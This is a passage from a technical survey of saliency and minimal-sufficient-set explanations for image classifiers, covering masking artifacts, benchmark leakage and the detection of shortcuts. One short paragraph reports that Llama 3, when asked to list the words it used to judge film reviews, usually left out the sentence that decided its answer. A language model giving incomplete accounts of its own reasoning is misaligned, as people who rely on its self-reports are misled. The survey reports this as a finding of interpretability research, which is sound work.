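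Dropping the confidence requirement changes the share most for ConvNeXt, raising it from 13% to 98%. Chockler and colleagues infer that this network can assign a label from few pixels but needs many to do so with high confidence. Either figure could be relevant. The 13% applies to evidence that can replace nearly the whole picture, while the 98% includes weak cues that would decide the label if little else were visible.

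### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A sufficient set can also stop being sufficient when more of the photograph is visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a ladybug that ResNet50 recognizes with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more from the same photograph (10, according to the figure caption) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label is "ladybug" again.

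The small set is sufficient only when everything else is masked. A stricter definition in the same paper requires the label to stay the same under every partial masking of the remaining pixels. For a set of 10 patches on a 7 by 7 grid, testing this would require checking about 550 billion images, so Kelly and Chockler's algorithm approximates it by checking a much smaller series of them.

Besides sufficient sets, they define two other kinds, each as small as its condition allows:

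- A *necessary* set changes the label when it is masked and everything else stays visible. Its members need not be necessary features.
- A *complete* set is both sufficient and necessary. The name has nothing to do with the sum rule.

Their algorithm finds a complete set by going down a list of pixels ranked by responsibility and testing two images at each step. One contains only the pixels selected so far, and the other contains the remaining pixels. It stops when the first image has the original label with enough confidence and the second doesn't. This takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) has since adopted the definitions of sufficient and complete sets for medical images.

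The label the network gives after a complete set is masked can show what the masked pixels contributed. The network labels the ladybug a "leaf beetle" when its complete set is masked. It labels a photograph of a colobus monkey as a guenon, another kind of monkey, when the muzzle is masked, which suggests that it uses the muzzle to tell the two apart.

Complete sets capture some of the evidence that a sufficient set omits. In the boat image, the complete set contains both the boat and the watermark, because either one still supports the label when the other is masked. But in the spam message, {prize, claim} is complete even though it leaves out "bank" and "details", because the other minimal set also contains "prize". A complete set can therefore miss evidence when the minimal sets overlap, just as a SIS-collection can.

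Kelly and Chockler also measured how much of an image each kind of set covers. Across three networks, the average sufficient set covered about 4% of the image, while a complete set with the same confidence as the original photograph covered about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set gave the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image, so this small explanation left nearly all of the network's confidence unexplained. Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image.

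### How the counting rules change the answer

A coarse grid merges neighboring cues. If both eyes of a cat fall in the same patch, no search over patches can find a separate set for each. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) avoids a fixed grid by dividing the visible area into new pieces at every step, so the pieces shrink as the search proceeds. Cutting the area into more pieces, up to 32 at a time, gave smaller sets and more of them. For a photograph of a cat, the search found six non-overlapping sets, including one with the left ear and one with the stripes on the body.

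The number of minimal sets can depend heavily on how much they may overlap. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that needs about half of the pixels to be green. On a 7 by 7 grid where 24 green patches are enough, an all-green image has about 63 trillion minimal sets, but at most two that don't overlap. The gap is smaller in real networks. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) used beam search on the same grid with the same 90% rule, but it allowed more overlap and masked patches by blurring them. It found an average of 6.9 sets per image for VGG19, compared with about 1.2 when sets may not share a patch. Averages for the 13 networks it tested ranged from 6.8 to 12.6. The networks differed more on individual images, such as a photograph for which one network had 50 sets and others had between 3 and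 19.

When Chockler and colleagues lowered the older software's threshold on VGG19 from 90% to 40% and then 10% of the original confidence, the share of images with a single minimal set fell from 83% to 63% and then 39%. But at 10%, only a fifth of the sets gave the original label as the top one. The effect of the threshold depends on the network. Jiang and colleagues removed patches from minimal sets one at a time and counted the reduced sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet50 had about 300 per image, and Swin-T, a transformer, had more than 7,000. A transformer like this loses confidence gradually as patches are removed, so much more of its evidence falls just below a 90% cut-off.

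Replacing the hidden patches with gray instead of blur lowered ConvNeXt's average from 10.3 minimal sets to 9.4 and raised Swin-T's from 8.9 to 10.0, which reversed their order.

With the 90% rule and no overlap, a single minimal set leaves out a second one in roughly 5–50% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the network and the search. If any set that yields the top label counts, a single set leaves out another in nearly all photographs for two of the three networks tested and in about a third for the other. Correct predictions also tend to have more sets. Using the top-label rule, Kawano and colleagues found that 54% of ResNet-101's predictions with one set were right, compared with 94% of those with ten or more. Someone who examines only a network's mistakes will therefore underestimate how often its predictions have several sets.

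Omitting a set loses little if the set on display contains the cat's left ear and the missing one contains the right ear. It matters when the missing set contains something like the tennis shorts, and none of these studies counted how often that happens. Naming the contents of each set and looking for patterns across many images could show how often it does. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, do this with labels such as "head" and "wing", then select a short list of part combinations that covers as many images as possible. But in the version that also records how parts are positioned, they removed all relations involving the background, the ones a reviewer looking for shortcuts would want to see first. They considered the background uninformative and removed these relations even though the rules then covered fewer images.

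## Whether masking features is a fair test of what a model needs

The counts of minimal sets in the previous section changed when researchers hid patches with gray instead of blurring them, although the networks and photographs stayed the same. Supporters of short maps and of full maps both depend on masking, since SIS and SHAP both run the model on partly masked inputs.

Testing a network on a masked photograph only shows how it responds to that masked photograph. To conclude anything about the original, we have to assume that masking removes information and has no other effect. This assumption can fail because the network reacts to how strange the masked image is, or because the outline of the masked area reveals the class.

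### Unfamiliar inputs

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%, so the visible 10% of pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. The original network failed mainly because its training data contained nothing like these images.

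Masking can also push a network towards one particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study this effect, known as *missingness bias*. In their example, a network finds a tumor in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumor visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without masking. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the predictions on ordinary inputs and $q_c$ on masked ones, the bias is:

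$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

A network that predicts "healthy" for 50% of ordinary scans and 90% of masked ones has a bias of 0.37. Part of such a shift can be reasonable, since the network should predict "healthy" when the mask hides a tumor. But the shift remained when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches unmasked, where tumors are most likely to be.

Missingness bias can change both the size and the number of minimal sets. Suppose a tumor covers two patches, each of which adds 1 to the network's score for "tumor", and the network predicts "tumor" when the score is above 0. Without bias, each patch is a minimal sufficient set. If the black patches lower the score by 1.5, neither patch is enough alone, and the only minimal set contains both. The explanation then no longer shows that the two patches are redundant, although the network and scan are the same.

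For a healthy scan, the bias instead favors the prediction. The fully masked scan scores −1.5, so the network predicts "healthy" with no features visible. SIS then returns no set, which is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't help with the tumor scan, where the bias works against the prediction.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the network's class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. It learns $W$ and $b$ from pairs of ordinary and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction on the masked input matches the network's prediction on the ordinary one. In the tumor example, it could add 1.5 back. With four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers in total. The bias depends on how much of the input is masked, so they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.

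On one of the three medical image datasets, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while masking with the average color instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. Retraining the network on masked images worked best for brain scans, leaving a bias of 0.0007. XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, showed more bias on two tabular datasets when it used its built-in support for missing values.

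The correction is limited as a test of individual features because it pushes the network towards its original prediction even when the mask hides the tumor. It can restore the right share of each class across a dataset without showing which patches supported the prediction for one scan. Any minimal set of features found afterwards also describes the corrected model rather than the original.

### The same photograph with three masks

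A small example shows how much can depend on the masking value. A photograph shows a black crow (brightness 0) on white snow (brightness 1). The model's confidence in "crow" is the brightness of the surroundings minus the brightness of the bird, so it is 1 for the full photograph. The threshold is 0.7. The average brightness in the dataset is 0.5, and blurring raises the crow's brightness to 0.25 and lowers the snow's to 0.9.

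| Mask | Everything masked | Only the crow visible | Only the snow visible | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 | {snow} |
| Average gray | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | {crow, snow} |
| Blur | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.75 | {crow}, {snow} |

A black mask doesn't change a black crow, so the bird seems unnecessary. With a gray mask, neither region alone contrasts enough with the mask to bring the model's score up to the threshold. Blurring leaves a faint bird on a bright background, and making either region sharp again is enough to reach the threshold. With a weaker blur, even the fully blurred image could score above the threshold, in which case SIS would return no set.

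All three results are correct for their own masks. They disagree because the model responds to contrast, which no single region has by itself.

Carter and colleagues also considered replacing masked features with values drawn at random from the dataset. For a linear model, this has the same effect on average as using the mean, and they found the two roughly equivalent for neural networks. They chose the mean because it takes less computation and always gives the same answer. This agreement only modestly supports using the mean, because drawing each pixel separately produces static, which also doesn't look like a real photograph. The verified sets described earlier don't depend on a single masking value.

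### Retraining on masked images

One remedy is to make masked images familiar. Hooker and colleagues do this with a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain), which compares saliency methods as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
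4. Repeat for larger shares. The better the map, the faster accuracy should fall.

An artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, shows why retraining helps. The researchers removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would if the removed features had been informative. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

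In ROAR tests on photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking, even though SmoothGrad's maps look cleaner. A SmoothGrad variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better.

But retraining produces a new network, which may rely on different features from the original. Suppose every boat photograph in a dataset has a watermark, and a network recognizes boats only by the watermark. An accurate map marks the watermark. When ROAR removes it from every photograph, the new network learns to recognize hulls instead and accuracy stays the same, so the accurate map scores no better than one that marks a patch of sky.

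Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They remove pixels in stages and expect accuracy to fall sharply once every redundant cue is gone. In the boat example, accuracy would drop after they had removed both the watermark and the hull, but the drop wouldn't show which of the two the original network used.

They also tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. The methods then scored so similarly that the test barely distinguished them. Good accuracy after retraining shows that the remaining pixels contain information about the label, but not that the original network used it. This distinction matters for the networks trained on 5% of each image's pixels in the next section.

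### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the mask itself. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of images from classes A and B, and the pixels at the far left and far right are black in every image. A selector classifies each full image, then keeps only the left pixel for class A or the right pixel for class B and masks everything else with gray.

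A second network trained on these masked images can learn that a visible left pixel means A, and will then classify every image correctly from a one-pixel explanation. But the left pixel is black in both classes, so all the information about the class comes from the selector's choice of position and none from the pixel's value.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a general definition. Let $v$ be the positions the selector keeps, $a$ the values at those positions, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the selector chose $v$. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some of the selections it makes:

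$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \ne P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

In the toy case, the left side is 1 for class A and the right side is 1/2.

Real methods also encode the answer in their choice of features. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together. One of them, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. They checked the selected pixels with EVAL-X, a separate network trained on randomly masked images. EVAL-X can't learn the selector's code because random masks are unrelated to the class. From the same pixels, its accuracy was only 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They also proved that when the features fully determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, one selected feature is always enough to encode the answer.

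On chest X-rays, L2X's selections gave an accuracy of 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is little better than guessing.

This problem mainly affects explanations from a jointly trained selector. SIS runs the original network, which was not trained on SIS's masks and so could not learn a code from them. A mask's shape can still affect the prediction if the network already recognizes that shape. In the crow example, {snow} is sufficient with a black mask because the masked area is shaped like a crow.

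### Leakage in the benchmarks

In ROAR, the same leak can make a good map score poorly. If a map marks the object precisely, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and the retrained network can use that shape to classify the image. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

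Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors (1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Where neighboring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first, and checked whether the rankings agreed. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed color and retrained the model, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, meaning no agreement. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings much less, so ROAD skips it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

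ROAD fills in pixels from their neighbors, which works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favor blurry maps. They smoothed finished maps without using the network or the photographs, so the smoothing couldn't add any information about the network. It still improved the average score in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 76 to 78 under ROAD.

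Removing one compact block of pixels damages an image more than removing the same number of scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from bird photographs and retrained, accuracy was 62% if the pixels were chosen at random and 5% if they formed a single randomly placed block. A map that marks whole regions can therefore score better on these benchmarks than a map of scattered pixels without describing the network any better.

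### Cues that control which other cues matter

Short explanations can also encode by leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter. Puli and colleagues built images with a colored patch and two animals, one above the other. The color determined which animal gave the image its label. They then scored explanations with ROAR, EVAL-X and their own measure, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a large penalty for information carried by the selection. Higher scores are better:

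| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The bottom animal, in every image | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The third explanation encodes, because the selector used the color but didn't show it. ROAR still gives it the top score. EVAL-X ranks it below the best explanation but above the bottom animal, which doesn't encode. STRIPE-X ranks both encoding explanations last, below −0.69, the score for guessing.

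A low STRIPE-X score suggests that an explanation is missing something, but it doesn't measure how useful the explanation is. Someone may well learn more from seeing the animal that matters than from seeing one that is often irrelevant. STRIPE-X also relies on trained networks to estimate the probabilities, so their errors can affect the score.

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, a selector that learns from a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. On artificial data, with no fixed limit on the number of features selected, it always selected the controlling feature, while the jointly trained methods did so 24–62% of the time. But when Puli and colleagues allowed it only one patch per image, that limit left no room for the color, a cue that mattered, and REAL-X omitted it every time.

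Language models can also leave out such cues. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list all the words it had used. Each review described the writer's day and the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

A minimal set found by masking can have the same gap. If a model treats a blank final sentence as "no swap", the adjective describing the film is enough on its own to produce the prediction in an ordinary review. The final sentence then appears in the set only when it signals a swap, although the model's answer depends on it in both cases.

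### Separating a real cue from an artifact

Researchers can control for both the strangeness of a masked image and the shape of the mask by comparing the image with a second version that has the same mask but fills the visible positions with pixels from images of other classes. Because the mask is the same, a difference in the model's confidence has to come from the visible pixels.

Suppose a model predicts "boat" with 0.95 confidence when only the hull is visible and everything else is gray. If filling the hull's pixels from photographs without boats lowers the average confidence to 0.10, the hull itself supports the prediction. If the average is still 0.93, the mask is responsible. In the toy case with two pixels, the swap would change nothing, which reveals the code. Averaging over many replacement images is best, because any one may contain evidence of its own.

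| Claim about a minimal set | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|
| The model keeps its decision on this masked input | Yes, for the masking value used |
| No single feature can be dropped from the set | Yes, if checked, for the masking value used |
| The visible pixels support the decision | Only if swapping them lowers the confidence |
| The image contains two separate pieces of evidence | Only if both sets pass the swap test and remain sufficient with other masks |
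| The model relies on these features in ordinary images | Not from masking alone |

The last claim needs a test on otherwise intact images. One could paste the watermark onto photographs of empty lakes, then repeat the test with an unrelated mark of the same size. If only the watermark produces the label "boat", it can cause errors in realistic conditions. If neither mark does, the watermark may still be sufficient against a gray background, but other evidence outweighs it in a full photograph, as happened with the small set of pixels from the ladybug.

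## Whether sparse maps expose or hide shortcuts in image models

Researchers can test for a shortcut they already suspect, for example by pasting a watermark onto photographs of empty lakes. Saliency maps are meant to reveal shortcuts that no one has suspected yet, but researchers disagree about whether sparse maps can do this. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly used convolutional networks, which were then the standard image classifiers. Tests on vision transformers and medical images followed in 2025 and 2026.

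### Networks that need only 5% of the pixels

A network *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. Carter and colleagues described this in the paper that introduced Batched Gradient SIS. Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation doesn't show up as low accuracy on test images, because the meaningless pixels can predict the class there too. It also differs from an adversarial attack because nobody alters the pixels that stay visible.

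They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, they looked for a set of pixels that kept the confidence at 99%. The average set covered 2.2–2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels.

Networks are often overconfident, so the researchers also rescaled the confidences to match the networks' real accuracy. The sets grew to 2.9% and 3.5% of the image for two of the networks. For the third they grew to 8.3%, though only 23 images still reached the threshold.

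In a second experiment, they kept the 5% of pixels that BackSelect had masked last in each image and set the rest to zero. They tested the original networks on these images, then trained new networks on them from scratch. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
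| Original network, random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| New network, selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| New network, random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The original networks were almost as accurate on the selected pixels as on the full images, and on average slightly more confident. Their accuracy fell to chance on random pixels, so they were not simply giving the same answer to any mostly blank image.

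Four volunteers classified 100 of these images with 19.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, and people typically classify about 94% of full images correctly. The volunteers' accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels visible and to 68.2% with 50% visible. They didn't see random subsets of the same size, so part of their difficulty may be that any scattered pixels are hard to read.

### What the retrained networks learned

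Carter and colleagues take the new networks' accuracy as proof that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. But as the previous section explained, a new network can learn from the positions of the visible pixels as well as from their values. BackSelect chose the pixels to support the class that the original network had predicted, so their positions may reveal that prediction.

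Their own figures strengthen the doubt. A ResNet20 trained on full images is 92.5% accurate, but one trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected is 94.9% accurate. Removing 95% of an image can't add information about its class, so the improvement must come from the selection, which a more accurate network guided. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's selections reaches 92.5%, well below the 95.2% it reaches on full images. In all six such pairings, the new network's accuracy was within two points of the selecting network's.

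Training another network on the masks without the pixel values would show how well the positions alone predict the label. Until someone does that, the retrained accuracy is weak evidence about what the pixels contain. This objection doesn't apply to the original networks' accuracy on the selected pixels, because those networks never trained on the masks.

The selected pixels also worked poorly on networks that were not used to choose them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a ResNet18 with a different random initialization scored 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns can support the same predictions and that each network learns its own.

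A less worrying explanation is that BackSelect may find pixels that happen to trigger a particular network when everything else is masked but play little part in its ordinary predictions. An image of 1,024 pixels has more than $10^{86}$ subsets of this size, and BackSelect searches them for one that keeps that network confident. A shortcut that is really in the data, such as a watermark on every boat, should work on most networks trained on that data. Accuracies of 26–29% are above the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks share some of the patterns, but far from all.

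### Borders and backgrounds on ImageNet

On ImageNet, an average of 9.1% of the image was enough for Inception v3, a convolutional network, to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskins (tall fur hats) to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of these sets of sufficient pixels lay outside the object. The set for a pizza fell mainly on the outline of the plate and the table, and the set for a giant panda included bamboo. The sets for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of pixels in the sky.

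The fault varied in severity between networks. With only the selected 10% of pixels visible, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.9%, while ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. Retraining is less informative here than on CIFAR-10. A new Inception v3 trained on the selected pixels reached 71.4%, but another trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on which pixels stay visible.

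When Carter and colleagues combined the sets from 1,000 images, the pixels clustered along the borders. They infer that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds". This goes further than the evidence, because where the pixels fall also depends on the search algorithm. On ImageNet they ran only the gradient-based search, but on CIFAR-10 they also ran BackSelect, and the two algorithms selected pixels in different places. The gradient-based search favored the edges of the image even when it removed one pixel at a time. BackSelect favored the bottom border for ResNet20 because of how it broke ties between pixels. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the center.

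Carter and colleagues reply that the maps correctly show what is sufficient, because every set passed the sufficiency test on the network, whichever algorithm found it. They are right, and border pixels can therefore support the predictions. But this doesn't mean that the network depends on the border when the rest of the photograph is visible, or that pixels on the object wouldn't also have been sufficient.

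### An exposed fault or an unreadable one

These results are the best argument for using minimal sets to look for faults. XRAI or SmoothGrad would probably have highlighted a neat patch of the pizza, and a reviewer would have approved the network. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to match human expectations can mislead people into thinking a network works as intended. A search that selects pixels only by whether they are sufficient for the prediction can instead return a plate or a patch of sky.

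The size of the sets is also a warning sign, one that can be read without interpreting the pixels. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the networks' lower confidence on those images should have made the sets larger. Averaging several networks produced larger sets and higher accuracy. Hiding a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing also enlarged the sets. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary images but raised it by 6 points on images with blur, noise and other damage.

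The opposing view is that a reviewer who sees 24 scattered pixels learns that something is odd but not what to fix. The reviewer could test the role of the bamboo by photographing a panda without it, but has no obvious experiment to try with the CIFAR-10 pixel sets. Those sets also fail on other networks, so they may not correspond to anything in the data that a person could remove.

Sparse maps expose shortcuts in some images and hide them in others. If a small set of pixels forms a recognizable object, the reviewer has a specific shortcut to test, but scattered pixels are only a general warning about the network. Neither kind of map rules out other shortcuts, because each explanation here was a single set of pixels.

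### Planting an artifact and looking for it

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance what a saliency map should highlight. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created cases with a known answer by planting shortcuts in the training images. They used hand X-rays labeled by stage of bone growth, knee X-rays labeled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag or a pair of stripes, or blurred the background.

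To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artifact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of those images switched to the artifact's class, they counted the network as dependent on the shortcut. They counted it as clean if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the artifact or class.

They then compared the saliency maps using a visual similarity score, where identical images score 1. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the bone-growth results for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients together, and for guided backpropagation separately. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

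| Maps compared | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on an image with the artifact, and an ideal map of the artifact alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Dependent and clean networks on an ordinary image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Dependent and clean networks on an image with the artifact | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

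The first row covers a reviewer who already suspects the artifact and chooses an image that contains it. The maps show the tag fairly well but fail on the blur, for which none of the four methods scored above 0.35 on any of the three datasets.

The second row covers a reviewer who doesn't know about the artifact and looks at ordinary images. High similarity is bad here because the faulty network's maps would look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. The figures support this for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did change. But maps from two clean networks with different random starts might differ just as much, and without that comparison it's unclear whether the change is a clue.

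Blur is a particular problem for sparse maps. A hospital tag takes up a small corner of the picture, so a sparse map can mark all of it. A blurred background may cover most of the picture, so a sparse map can mark only fragments of it, and readers can't tell from those fragments that the blur is what matters. But dense maps failed on the blur too, so making a map less sparse would not have been enough.

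### False alarms

A map can also mark an artifact that the network ignores. Adebayo and colleagues gave clean networks images with the tag and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.46–0.61 for bone growth and 0.73–0.81 for dog breeds. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity was higher for the clean networks (0.76) than for the networks that depended on the tag (0.71), so a reviewer using those maps to find the faulty network could easily have picked the wrong one.

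Part of the explanation may be that a tag has sharp edges and strong contrast. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments on watermarks and image lightness, concludes that a feature's salience drives explanations, rather than how informative the feature is for the task. A clean network may also respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction. In that case the map is accurate, and the mistake is to read a high score as proof that the prediction depends on the tag.

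A minimal sufficient set should give fewer false alarms of this kind, because checking features one at a time would remove a tag that does not support the prediction. However, none of these experiments tested such sets, and the masking itself can create a false alarm.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), people who saw only the predictions of a dependent network gave it a median of 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median only to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible artifacts. The only group to reject the network, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance.

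### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They first showed that the similarity measure can be uninformative. On a toy task with two shapes and a planted stripe, they compared ideal maps, which mark exactly the right area, with maps of random noise. On the test for a known artifact, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the random ones 0.965, which would count as near-perfect on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues used.

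Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a trained classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on data with a planted artifact and 100 on clean data.
2. Compute saliency maps for 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a map which kind of network produced it.
3. Test the classifier on maps from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

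The artifacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients, the classifier scored 0.72–0.83 on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, and 0.99–1.00 on 3dshapes, which has rendered solid objects. On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate even on images that had no artifact and belonged to a class that never had one in training. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

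This is good evidence against the claim that the maps contain no clue, but it doesn't give an auditor a usable test. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which had the same artifact it later had to detect, while an auditor usually has one network and doesn't know what the artifact is. The images in both datasets are also far simpler than photographs.

The result favors dense maps if the clue lies in faint scores all over the image, because a sparse map would delete them. A sparse map would keep the clue if it lies in the few highest scores. Cardozo and colleagues could have checked which is the case by removing the low scores and retraining the classifier, but they report no such test.

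### Making the artifact the only clue

Planting an artifact doesn't force a network to depend on it alone. If a network has learned the hospital tag but still uses the bones, a map that marks both is right, although it would score poorly against an ideal map of the tag. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by changing the labels too.

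Researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and relabeled each photograph at random, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images with the positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring a region, or changing its brightness or hue. Any network that scores well above 50% on new images must be using the alteration. For the 70% of networks that passed 95% accuracy, almost all of a map's total score should fall in the altered region.

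None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the total score in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would place 40% there. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the region, but most methods did not give the region more credit. SHAP was better at finding watermarks when they were more visible, although people most need help finding less visible artifacts. Visibility had no consistent effect otherwise.

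Zhou and colleagues also varied how much the bird itself said about the label. Let $r$ be the share of images that keep their original label, so that a network using only the bird $B$ has an accuracy $a_B$ of at most $r$. A network that uses the altered region $M$ can reach an accuracy of 1, with or without the bird, and guessing gives 0.5. The Shapley values for accuracy are then:

$$v_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a_B)\big], \qquad v_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_B - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big]$$

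The two add up to 1/2, so the altered region's share of the credit is $1.5 - a_B$, which is at least $1.5 - r$. If $r = 0.7$, for example, a map should give the region at least 80% of the credit. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though it is meant to approximate Shapley values.

The maps were better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. If only positive images have a watermark, the network can identify a negative image by the empty corner, and a correct map should mark that corner. Methods that hide parts of an image have trouble marking it, because hiding an empty corner doesn't create a watermark. SIS has the same limitation, because it returns no set when the negative answer is the network's default.

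Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it in a real audit. The developer trains a network that must use a known artifact, applies the method to that network, and checks whether the map marks the artifact.

### A shortcut that is only in the training images

A shortcut can cause an error on an image that doesn't contain it, and no saliency map of that image, sparse or full, can then mark the shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network learned to use the square and often misclassified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep.

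Their method, training feature attribution, draws the map on a training image instead. It has two steps. The first measures how similarly the training image and the test image pull on the network's weights $\theta$. With $L$ for the network's error on each image, the score is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

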